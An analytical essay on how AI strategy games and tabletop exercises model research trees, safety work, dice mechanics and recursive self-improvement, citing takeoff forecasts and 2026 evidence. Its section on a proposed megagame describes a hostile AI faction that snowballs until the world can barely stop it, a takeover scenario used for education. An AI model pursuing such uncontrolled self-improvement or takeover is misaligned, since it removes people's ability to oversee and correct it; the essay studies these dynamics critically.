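The AI start-up Mechanize argues that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged", and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. Another reply, summarised in *human agency at stake*, is that the paths through the technology tree diverge instead of converging. A player of Intelligence Rising who accepts either reply might want to steer research towards a kind of AI that isn't on the chart, but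 would have to persuade the facilitator to add it.

Unlike Mechanize, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed the game, conclude that "there is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow." They seem to have meant their tree as one plausible path, but it is the only one players see in four hours of play.

Levels make progress look like a series of clear thresholds, but METR's time horizon can rise by minutes or hours from one model to the next, with no obvious point where a new kind of AI begins. Thresholds make agreements easier, because teams can promise to stop at level three and everyone knows what that means. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games often ended better when players paused before AGI or CAIS. This may be good advice for real companies, but they would need to know how close they were to either one. In the online game, the player running Alphabet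 could see the board and still thought research into human-level decision-making would be enough for transformative AI, then learned there was another step.

### What one card assumes

In the opening example, Alphabet's general language model attracted talent and unlocked two applications, prompt continuation and automated propaganda. Automated propaganda adds soft power, which a team can use to shape public opinion, attract talent and develop legislation.

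Much of this was a good guess, but the game understates how much users discover for themselves. A team in the game has to put talent into an application before benefiting from it, which suits a world in which companies decide what their models are for. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a model that continues text, in 2020, and users soon found that it could also translate, summarise and write simple code.

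The propaganda card also adds influence but lists no downside. A real company that used its language model for propaganda might lose researchers and customers when people found out, which would reduce its talent and budget. The facilitator can add these losses, but a team that reads only the card will see an easy gain.

The simplified game lists many of the harms separately, as "concerns" attached to AI applications. This design favours the view that governments should regulate how people use AI. Others want rules for the most capable models themselves, because a model may be able to help with a cyberattack before any company has built a product for that purpose. Below the top level, a player who wants such rules cannot point to a listed concern until someone develops the application.

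Listed concerns also treat harm as following from a technology in much the same way in every game. Johnson used similar reasoning in Civilization IV, where either plastics or nuclear fission can lead to environmentalism, because he thought both would make people more aware of ecological damage. People who think society shapes technology would object that the effects of propaganda depend on who runs it, what the law allows and whether the public trusts the news. Players can influence all of these through policy actions, so the game is less deterministic than its cards. But a government team that waits for concerns to appear will still prepare only for harms the designers thought of.

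### Two lanes and one model

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the tree and the game's pace both fitted AI progress through 2024 surprisingly well. The tree included language modelling and reinforcement learning, which have both been central to recent progress, but companies combined them in the same systems.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a language model that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, basing the rewards on people's judgements of its answers. From 2024, companies also rewarded language models for solving mathematical and programming problems. By 2026, the leading models could use software, write and run code, and work towards a goal over many steps. They had learned language from enormous amounts of text and then practised tasks in simulated working environments, so their development drew on both lanes.

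Separate lanes give a company a reason to specialise, because a team that splits its talent equally makes slower progress in each. In reality, progress in language made reinforcement learning far more useful, because a system that already understands instructions needs much less trial and error to learn a new task. A tree with arrows between the lanes would have represented this better. For example, the second level of reinforcement learning could have required the first level of language, just as the compass requires both iron working and sailing.

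In the same way, a government that fears autonomous agents could restrict the reinforcement learning lane and leave language models alone. By 2026, restricting that lane would have meant restricting the training of the models that companies were selling as chatbots and writing assistants. A player who learned from the game that reinforcement learning and language models were separate could propose a rule that looks narrow but covers most of the industry.

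The end points have also become harder to tell apart. A company can sell a general model for thousands of different tasks, as in Drexler's picture, and the same model can pursue a goal with little supervision, as the game's definition of AGI requires. Nobody has built RTAI yet, so these models are not enough to show which end point is more likely, but a team may not face a clear choice between the two.

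### Safety as a list of projects

The tree also contains AI safety technologies, which teams complete by assigning talent to them. Researchers who work on safety can't advance capabilities in the same turn. A government can pay for safety work, or two rival companies can share it. Completed safety technologies count in a team's favour when the game determines whether its advanced AI is safe.

The designers of the game's technology tree had to assume that safety is a known set of projects that researchers can finish. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies hastily assign talent to the "missing" safety technologies as they approach RTAI. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities until all safety research is complete, then secretly advances it anyway. Players can easily understand the treaty because they can count the remaining safety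 technologies on the board. A real treaty with the same wording would be almost impossible to apply, since nobody has a complete list of the safety research that advanced AI will need.

Some of the projects would be very hard to finish in reality. In the online game, Alphabet persuaded the American team to put all its talent into coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would share if they knew more and had thought for longer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a set of goals exists, and researchers don't know how to work it out or build it into a machine. In the game, a government could complete this technology by assigning enough researchers and rolling well.

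People who see alignment as an engineering problem will find the list of projects natural, because they can divide the work into parts, such as better tests or ways to inspect a model's reasoning, and measure progress on each. Critics who think the field doesn't yet understand the problem would reject the list itself, and more talent or better dice rolls wouldn't resolve their objection. Others expect that the most important safety work will be possible only once researchers can study very advanced systems, so a team couldn't finish it before then.

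Safety work can also go out of date, so a permanent list of completed safety technologies makes early investment look safer than it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves warn that a laboratory may not have time to adapt safety research to a system it wasn't designed for. If the game followed that warning, a safety technology that a team completed at level two might need more work at level four, and a company that jumped ahead would lose some of its protection.

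The tree also separates safety from capabilities, although the same research can contribute to both. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A designer who listed it only as a safety technology would leave out its commercial value. A treaty that encouraged all safety research would also have sped up the race.

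Researchers have drawn similar charts outside games. *tech tree for secure multipolar ai* presents one that Linda Petrini built with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It can help funders see which projects depend on others. But one reader asked what would stop AGIs from operating outside the system, since a private group with enough chips could continue without it. Even if every project on a safety chart is completed, people are protected only from the AI systems whose developers use the results.

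## How do research allocation and dice set the pace of breakthroughs?

A technology tree determines which discoveries come next but not how long they take. In Intelligence Rising, their pace depends on research allocation, which is how each team divides its limited talent among projects every turn, and on a dice pool, which is the set of dice a team rolls together for one attempt. A designer could move the arrival of advanced AI by decades by changing what a team has to roll, while keeping every technology in the tree.

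### What the designers have published

In the opening example, Alphabet rolled one die for each unit of talent and needed a 5 or 6. In the 2019 version that Avin and colleagues describe, teams roll the same way for development, so a company can discover a general language model and then fail to turn it into a product. The slides in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* give 5 or 6 as the target for actions in general and no separate target for research, so research probably uses the same one.

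The designers limited talent because they wanted to explore competition and scarcity in AI research, and they expected the tension to push players towards more creative solutions. A team has to assign all of its talent every turn, so a company that wants to slow down has to move its researchers to products or safety rather than leave them idle. This means rivals can agree to do different research but not less of it.

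Several important details are not public, including how many successes a technology needs, whether later levels need more than earlier ones, and whether spare successes carry over to the next turn. The facilitator also has some freedom to decide what a failed roll means. In the online game where all four teams agreed to halt most research, China's rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the large resources it had committed still brought recurring benefits, which grew into a big advantage in cyber power.

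### The sample game

The four-level game from earlier, with two-year turns and a limit of one level per turn, can show how much the dice rules matter. A team now rolls several dice at once and completes a level if any die shows a 5 or 6.

One die fails two times in three. If a team rolls n dice, the chance that all of them fail is (2/3)^n, so its chance of completing the level that turn is

P = 1 − (2/3)^n

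With three dice, the chance P of gaining a level in a turn is 70%, and with six it is 91%. A level takes 1/P turns on average, so all four take an average of 4/P turns, or 8/P years at two years per turn.

| Dice each turn | Chance of completing a level | Average time to the top | Chance of reaching the top in six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24 years | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 14.4 years | 45% |
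| 3 | 70% | 11.4 years | 75% |
| 6 | 91% | 8.8 years | 99% |
| 12 | 99% | 8.1 years | over 99.9% |

A company that doubles its researchers from three to six saves 2.6 years, less than a quarter of the time, and doubling them again to twelve saves less than nine months more. The minimum is eight years, even with a hundred dice.

A player who runs the American government might propose a crash programme that gives the leading company unlimited money and staff. In the sample game, this would be a waste if the company already had six dice. The government would do much better to support a company with one die, since a second die would cut its average wait from 24 years to 14.4. Under the dice rule, a huge, concentrated effort can't bring the leader a breakthrough much sooner, whereas people who favour crash programmes in the real world usually believe it can.

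The length of the session, which the facilitator can extend, affects AI progress in the game about as much as the number of researchers does. A company with three dice has a 25% chance of reaching the top in four turns, the shortest session the slides allow. Playing two more turns raises that chance to 75%, while doubling the company's researchers and keeping to four turns raises it to 69%.

### What a roll assumes about research

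In the sample game, each extra die adds two-thirds as much to the chance of success as the die before it. The third adds 15 percentage points and the sixth only 4, because a team needs just one success and any others are wasted. Real research can work the same way, since ten people looking for the same bug will often find it several times, and a bigger laboratory may have more researchers working on the same idea.

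But the diminishing returns depend heavily on how many successes a level needs. Suppose a team needs two successes in the same turn. With three dice, it has a 26% chance of completing a level each turn and takes 31 years on average to reach the top. With six dice, the chance is 65% and the average is 12 years. Doubling the researchers cuts the time by 60%, compared with 23% when one success is enough. Requiring two successes suits someone who thinks advanced AI needs a critical mass of talented people in one place.

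The number of successes a project needs also determines whether a company should specialise. If one success is enough, a company that puts all six dice on one project has a 91% chance of a breakthrough. If it puts three dice on each of two projects, it has the same chance of at least one breakthrough and gets both about half the time. Splitting is clearly better unless the company needs one of the projects urgently. But if each project needs two successes, a company that splits its dice has only a 45% chance of completing at least one project, compared with 65% for a company that concentrates on one. An observer who sees players concentrate their talent therefore can't draw conclusions about real companies without knowing which rule the players were under.

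In the sample game, a failed attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one. A company with three dice that has failed for three turns, or six years, has the same 70% chance next turn as one that has just started. The roll leaves out what real researchers learn from failure. They can rule out approaches that didn't work, which should improve their chances, and they can discover that the problem is harder than they thought, which should make them less confident.

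The second effect can be large. Suppose a player initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a level is impossible with current methods, and that if it is possible, the company has a 70% chance of reaching it each turn. After one failed attempt, the player should be 77% confident that the level is impossible, and after two, 92%. A sensible company might then try something else. In the sample game, it should always roll again because the players know that the level is possible and that they will eventually succeed.

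Rivals' rolls don't affect each other. If four companies have three dice each and share nothing, the first reaches the top after 8.8 years on average, compared with 11.4 years for one company alone. Adding three competitors speeds up the arrival of advanced AI as much as doubling one company's researchers would, because each company gets its own chance to be lucky. In reality, AI companies read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff, so an approach that fails at one is likely to fail at the others. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the extra competitors would save no time.

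Companies in Intelligence Rising can also publish their results, which helps rivals catch up, so its teams are less separate than those in this example. But separate rolls would still overstate how much competition by itself speeds up AI, and players who want to slow the race could conclude that there should be fewer companies. That would be a reasonable policy if laboratories failed mostly through bad luck, but much less useful if they were failing for the same reason.

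Luck also matters more to small teams than to large ones. A team with one die has a 44% chance of failing twice in a row, which sets it back four years, but a team with six dice has less than a 1% chance. A company with three dice still reaches the top before a company with six about 10% of the time, and they finish on the same turn about 25% of the time. A designer might want this just because it makes the game more exciting for players on the weaker team.

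The online game shows how much can depend on the number of dice. When Alphabet broke the agreement and pursued AGI, China attacked its headquarters and cut its talent to one, so Alphabet rolled a single die for AGI and failed. If it had started with six talent and needed one success, the attack would have reduced its chance from 91% to 33%. Attacking a company's researchers is so effective in the game only because the last step takes place in a single turn and the company can't build on earlier work. A real company close to finishing would probably have most of what it needed stored on computers in several places.

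### Dice or a points track

A points track is the main alternative to dice. Each turn, a team adds points to a running total and completes a technology when the total is high enough. CSER's modification of Civilization V uses a track. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains that certain buildings generate AI research points, and the first player to collect enough wins the science victory, which previously required launching a spaceship. Every research centre on the map also raises a shared risk counter, and everyone loses if it reaches 800.

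On a track, research effort accumulates as points, with no luck involved. Suppose a designer sets the points needed for each level so that three researchers take 11.4 years to reach the top, which is their average with dice in the sample game. Six researchers then take 5.7 years, compared with an average of 8.8 with dice, as long as there is no limit on levels per turn. A company with half as many researchers as its rival never finishes first unless it finds more researchers or slows the rival down, whereas dice can produce a close race from the same starting positions.

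Whether research advances on a points track or by dice affects how safe a leader feels. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer was so far ahead that they felt no pressure to build an unsafe number of research centres, so they waited until safety centres were available. The reviewer mostly blamed the difficulty setting, but the points track probably helped, because a player who is well ahead on a track can calculate that nobody will catch up. With dice, that player would have to worry about a rival's lucky roll and might take more risks.

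The reviewer mainly complained that the mod tells players exactly when AI will take over, although much of the real danger comes from not knowing. The reviewer also admitted that a game as long as Civilization wouldn't be much fun if it could end suddenly at an unknown point. Dice avoid part of this problem because players don't know when they will succeed, but players still know the odds. A team with three dice in the sample game knows that its chance is 70%, whereas a real laboratory may not know whether its chance is 70% or 7%. A designer could represent this uncertainty better by giving each level a secret target number.

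Avin worked on both games, but their formats explain the change from points to dice more simply than a change in Avin's view of research would. Civilization V already has players accumulate science points, and a modification that fits this system is much easier to build. At a table, dice save the facilitator from keeping a running total for every project of every team.

Dice fit the view that progress depends on rare insights. In 2017, a handful of researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Nobody could have scheduled that breakthrough by assigning a certain number of people to it. On this view, a larger laboratory has more chances to find the next important idea but can't be sure of finding it.

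A points track fits the view that AI improves mainly because companies steadily add compute and data. In *RSI Simulator*, a web game that the investment firm Paradigm released in August 2026, players build a superintelligence by investing labour, compute and data in research. Paradigm notes that AI development has followed some statistical laws with "surprising fidelity", particularly scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with the resources used to train it. If those laws continue to hold, a company that knows how fast its supply of chips will grow can predict a good deal about its future models.

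Someone who believes in scaling might still want dice. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on its training task, such as guessing the next word of a text. They don't predict when the model will be able to run a company or design a weapon. Technology levels in these games are defined by what AI can do, so even smooth scaling leaves the timing of each level uncertain.

A designer can also combine the two rules. If a level needs two successes in total and the team keeps any success it rolls, a team with three dice takes 18.5 years on average to reach the top, and a team with six takes 11.3. Turns can still fail, but they don't erase earlier progress. This seems closer to how research works than either of the simpler rules, and the facilitator only has to leave a token on the board.

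Contrary Research uses neither dice nor points in its game. It advertises "No luck" and tells players that the outcome depends on how well they plan, negotiate and anticipate other teams. A team might submit an order to spend $15 billion on domestic chip factories or to recruit three senior researchers with $10 million signing bonuses, and an AI game master decides what happens. The rules don't set how much progress a researcher adds, so players can't calculate the odds. Luck may still affect the outcome, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and could give the same order a different result in another session.

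### Researchers, chips and data

Designers also have to decide what counts as effort toward AI progress. Intelligence Rising's talent score became "AI R&D" once it also covered data and compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of how players increase it: Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, the American government gives more visas to AI researchers, China invests in chip manufacturing, and Tencent recruits through its popular video games.

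If a visa programme and a chip factory each add one point to a single score, researchers and chips are interchangeable. A company with plenty of researchers and almost no chips can then do as well as a rival with a balance of both. Paradigm instead treats labour, compute and data as complementary inputs, meaning that each is worth much less without the others, and concludes that "weak links dominate". Even an AI better than any human researcher would have to wait for the computers it needed to run its experiments.

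Suppose a company in the sample game has six dice, three from its researchers and three from its chips, and a blockade cuts off all its chips. If the game combines both inputs into a single score, the company still rolls three dice and has a 70% chance of completing the next level, and it loses an average of 2.6 years over the whole game. If research needs both inputs, the company rolls no dice and makes no progress until the blockade ends.

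Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress in their games but not stop it. The single score would tend to produce this result whatever the players did, because a team that loses some of its "AI R&D" keeps rolling with the rest. The finding may also be true of the real world, where companies, for example, would keep the chips they already had and could use them more efficiently. But the games are weak evidence for it, and a government planning its response to a blockade of Taiwan shouldn't rely on them.

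This matters because in around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and its military invaded and took over TSMC's chip factories. American companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, including those TSMC was planning in the United States. The facilitators had assumed that production in Arizona would start in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote their paper they expected delays until 2028. The difference is at most one turn, and few players would think to ask about it, but it could determine whether an American company has any new chips during the final race.

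The separate compute mechanic lets the designers treat chips differently from researchers. Researchers who leave for a rival take their knowledge with them. Chips stay where they are, but a blockade can stop new ones from arriving, and a government can count them. If a game models only talent, export controls on chips have nothing to restrict, and a player who wants to use them must rely on the facilitator to decide their effect.

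*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes rebuilding The Endgame with rules for five resources: fabrication (the ability to make chips), infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Without such rules, OpenAI can simply declare that it is releasing a new model. Under the proposal, a team would need a lot of talent, capital and time to acquire fabrication, which would be a bottleneck for the whole game. It would also need some compute to keep its existing models running and far more to train new ones.

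These rules would make the assumptions easier to find. A player who thinks chip factories take too long to build could point to the number and dispute it. Explicit resources would also answer the designer's complaint that OpenAI or the United States can do too much in a turn for the simulation to be useful.

Detailed resource rules take time to teach, and players who are converting capital into infrastructure and infrastructure into compute have less time to negotiate. Phoenix kept The Endgame light because he had very little time to teach it. Designers also have to choose a number for every conversion, and a team may find it easier to challenge one game master's judgement than twenty numbers that look measured. Paradigm is unusually open about this problem. Its game uses real economic models, but the firm set their parameters "for pedagogy rather than predictive accuracy" and warns that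 the results depend heavily on them.

Starting resources matter as much as the conversion rates. In December 2024, HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, ran a three-hour game called Age of Intelligence for 30 people. To reflect real differences, advanced economies began with larger research budgets and talent pools than emerging nations. How much this holds the poorer teams back depends on the rule for progress, so a designer could copy the inequality accurately and still get its effects badly wrong. If a rich country has six researchers and a poor one has three, the poor country takes twice as long on a points track but only 30% longer in the sample game.

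The proposal for the new Endgame also states that training models requires talent "(at least initially)". The designer includes this qualifier because they expect that AI systems may eventually do the work themselves. If that happens, the number of human researchers will no longer limit how many dice a company can roll.

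## How do the rules decide whether progress speeds itself up?

A game in which AI systems help with research needs numbers for how much each advance speeds up work on the next one and how much harder the next one is. People who disagree about takeoff speed mostly disagree about how these numbers compare. Suppose a new system doubles the speed of research. The next advance will arrive sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much work, and later if it takes more than twice as much.

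The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that machines could take over AI research completely without causing an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or if research had to wait for something the machines couldn't supply.

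The test is to suppose that AI algorithms become 1% more efficient while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the rate of further improvement rises by more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips. At exactly 1%, it continues at a steady exponential pace, and below 1% it gradually fizzles out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%, which is why companies have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady. AI could be different because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help improve the algorithms. When game designers write a feedback rule, they choose how strong this effect is.

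### Adding researchers

In Intelligence Rising, a company gains a point of talent from the general language model. This could mean that the model does some of the research, or that its success attracts researchers. The card in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* doesn't take a point from anyone else, so total research grows whichever explanation the facilitator gives, even though attracting researchers from rivals would hardly speed up AI research as a whole.

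This feedback is additive, because the company gains one point however many it already has. One point gives a company with three points of talent a third more research, but gives a company with nine only a ninth more. Additive feedback therefore weakens as a company grows and helps small companies more than large ones.

In the sample game, a company with three dice takes 11.4 years on average to reach the top. If it gains one die per level, it rolls three dice for the first level and six for the last, and the average falls to 9.8 years. Doubling the dice saves only about a year and a half because the limit of one level per turn cancels most of the benefit. On a points track with no such limit, the same feedback saves more than three years.

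| What happens to the number of researchers | Dice, at most one level per turn | Points track, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at three | 11.4 years | 11.4 years |
| It rises by one per level | 9.8 years | 8.1 years |
| It doubles with each level | 9.1 years | 5.3 years |

The difference is largest at the end, the part that matters for takeoff. If the number of researchers doubles with each level, the last level takes about four months on the points track but two years with dice, because each level takes at least one two-year turn. A company that starts with three dice takes 2.8 years on average to finish the first level. Its research can therefore never speed up by more than 42%, which makes a fast takeoff impossible in this game whatever the players believe.

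Intelligence Rising probably has a similar limit, because teams assign their talent only once per turn. A facilitator could let a company climb two levels at once, but only by making an exception.

In the game's second feedback loop, AI products add to a company's budget, which pays for more talent. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar loop, in which more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. In Intelligence Rising, hiring also uses one of a team's two policy actions, so the number of turns limits this loop as well.

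### Multiplying research speed

Feedback is multiplicative if each advance multiplies the speed of research. Suppose the first of four steps takes 12 months, all four need the same amount of work, and each one doubles research speed. The steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total, compared with 48 months without feedback. A fifth step would take about three weeks. Even an endless series of steps would finish within 24 months, which matches Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Real systems would run into physical limits first, but a game with only four or six levels may end before players reach those limits.

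The result changes if the steps get harder. If each step takes twice as much work as the one before, doubling research speed only offsets the extra work, and four steps take 48 months again. If each takes three times as much work, they take 97.5 months, or about eight years. Two players can therefore agree that every new AI system will double the speed of research and still disagree about whether the whole process will take two years or eight. A card that doubles research speed commits the game to a fast takeoff unless another rule makes later levels harder.

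Multiplicative feedback also turns small leads into large ones. Suppose two companies follow the 22.5-month path, but one starts three months late. When the leader completes its fourth step, the other company is only halfway through its third. Without feedback, a company three months behind is never more than a quarter of a step behind. When there is feedback, players will find it much harder to slow the race, since a company that pauses for three months at the wrong time could lose its position. They may conclude that real companies can't risk a pause, when the danger in the game came mostly from its feedback rule.

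### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures feedback with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. If the multiplier is 5, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without help from any AI built after 2024. The multiplier leaves out gains from using many more chips.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the multiplier at four milestones. It also estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI. Dividing that time by the multiplier gives a rough time for each step with AI's help.

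| Milestone | Multiplier | Time for humans to reach the next milestone | Time at this multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, better than the best human programmer | 5 | 4 years | 10 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human researcher but faster | 25 | 19 years | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 5 months |
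| Superintelligence, vastly better than humans at every mental task | 2,000 | | |

The estimates in the last column are too slow, because the company's AI keeps improving between milestones. When Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise gradually during each step, the steps typically took about four, four and two months. Their median forecast puts superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder, but their 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years. In the scenario, the same stretch takes nine months.

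In the table, the work for each step grows about fivefold, from 4 years to 19 to 95. The multiplier also grows fivefold at first, from 5 to 25, so the first two steps take roughly the same time. It then grows tenfold, to 250. If it rose only to 125, the third step would take nine months, the same as the second, and the steps would not get shorter. Much of the acceleration in this forecast thus depends on how much better a superintelligent researcher is than a superhuman one. A sceptic would have to dispute that estimate, and nobody has been able to observe either kind of researcher.

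Kokotajlo and Lifland based these numbers partly on surveys and partly on judgement. For the superhuman coder, they assumed that AI makes coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because companies still have to wait for experiments to run and human scientists still choose which ones to try. For the superhuman researcher, they used three methods. Adding up individual speed-ups gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods, which relied mainly on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. In one survey, they asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best employee. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

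They compare their assumptions with those of Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy was an early formal model of takeoff. Both use a parameter called r, which is the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total effort put into AI algorithms doubles. Suppose r is 2 and AI does all the research. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but AI now works four times as fast, so that doubling takes half as long. This gives the same series of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

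According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that r would be 2 when AI has fully automated AI research. Their own worked examples use about 2.3 and 4, and they say they tend to estimate higher values because they put more weight on jumps in the quality of AI's thinking. With an r of 4, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the one before. A designer could put r on a card and let players choose it, but most groups would need an example like this one to understand the choice.

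The AI Futures Project has since replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which comes with a warning that evidence supports only some of its parameter values. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. Feedback in the early stages can therefore change the timeline as well as the speed of a takeoff.

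It isn't clear whether the AI Futures exercise uses the multiplier. The AI Futures Project offers the exercise through a request form and doesn't seem to have published the facilitator's rules. Adler recalls that his AI character became more capable each round, including at training more powerful systems, but he doesn't mention a calculation. The multiplier may affect the exercise only indirectly, through the pace copied from *AI 2027*. In that case, AI progress follows a script, and the rules contain no number that a player who thinks r is below 1 could dispute.

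Other groups' advertisements suggest that the premise stays the same when the dates change. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028, nine months later than the original, with an AI that works like a remote employee. "From here, progress accelerates," the event page reads. Someone could accept the new date and still expect progress to continue at its old pace, if they thought the AI could write code but not decide which experiments were worth running.

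Each turn in Montréal covers one to three months, which lets the facilitator handle acceleration. In *AI 2027*, the three steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence take about five months, three months and one month. One-month turns give players several chances to act during the first two steps and one during the last, but with three-month turns the last step can begin and end between two decisions. In Munich, the München AI Future Scenarios group ran its *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* with one-month turns of about ten minutes each. Players there could follow a fast takeoff more closely than players in a three-month round, but had a third of the time to think about each decision.

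### The snowball

In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, the designer who wants to rebuild The Endgame proposes a "snowball effect" for the AI faction. By "Tier 6", the AI would be almost impossible to stop unless the whole world dropped everything to fight it, and even that might be too late. The designer argues that starting humans and AI on equal terms would be boring and unrealistic, and that if humanity does lose to AI, it will happen "slowly, then all at once".

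People who expect a slow takeoff would call this unrealistic. They might expect governments and companies to have tier-five systems by the time a hostile AI reached tier six, and to use them to find and contain it. The snowball rule assumes that the AI's advantage grows faster than the defences that other AI systems make possible, and that greater ability quickly becomes power over computers, money and armies. But a system could be brilliant at research and still have to wait years for someone to build the factories it needed.

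The designer justifies the snowball by comparing progress towards superintelligence to an exponential curve, but exponential growth alone doesn't make the last tiers arrive faster. If the AI's abilities double every six months and each tier is one doubling, every tier takes six months. The AI gains more ability in absolute terms at each tier, but humans get as much time to respond to the sixth tier as to the first. The proposal's sudden ending requires either doublings that get faster or a threshold above which humans can no longer resist.

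The same proposal also includes AI research with "diminishing returns". A self-improving AI can still snowball under this rule, but whether it does depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the first tier takes six months and each tier needs twice as much work as the last. If each tier triples the AI's research speed, each takes less time than the one before, and the AI reaches tier six after 16 months. If each tier makes research only 50% faster, each takes longer than the one before. Reaching tier six then takes almost seven years, including more than two for the last tier alone.

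A designer may still have a good reason to choose the first version. The proposed game is partly for public education, and people who have never considered a sudden loss of control may learn more from playing through one than from playing through a gradual decline. As with fast timelines, a scenario can be worth rehearsing even if it is unlikely, so players should know whether the designer is claiming that it is likely or only that it is worth rehearsing.

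### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point made research 15% more productive, seven points would nearly triple research effort. AI alone could then supply the growth in research effort that has so far come from hiring more people and buying more chips.

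Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to research effort, so seven points would less than double it. Their estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In a survey for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gain.

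This is evidence against a takeoff that had already begun, but weak evidence about the next few years. The 9% is an average, so if the first 12 points had each added 7% and the last four had each added 16%, the total would still be about fourfold, and AI would already have passed the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from each new model, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress, which the talent card and the progress multiplier have to put a number on.

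Those who expect strong feedback can point to how quickly AI companies have adopted their own systems. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI systems. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company's median researcher goes from spending almost nothing a day on AI agents in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison suspects the jump after July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

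These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster their research goes. Code output doesn't measure research speed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's research would have sped up eightfold only if writing code had been the only thing slowing it down.

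A more direct test compared AI with humans on a single research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and the outlet reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The contest suits AI because a program can check every result. But people had already found the easy improvements, so the test may understate what the same models could do on a newer problem.

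*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the fruit that is easiest to reach. A company that adopts such an agent will see a burst of progress and could mistake it for the beginning of a takeoff. Progress slows once only the high fruit is left, unless a better robot arrives first.

A shortage of chips could also hold back AI researchers, as Paradigm's game assumes. Attempts to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments have been inconclusive. A designer therefore can't yet tell whether better AI should give a company more dice when it has no new chips.

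Forecasters were divided even before most of this evidence appeared. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast isn't directly comparable with the study's, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress.

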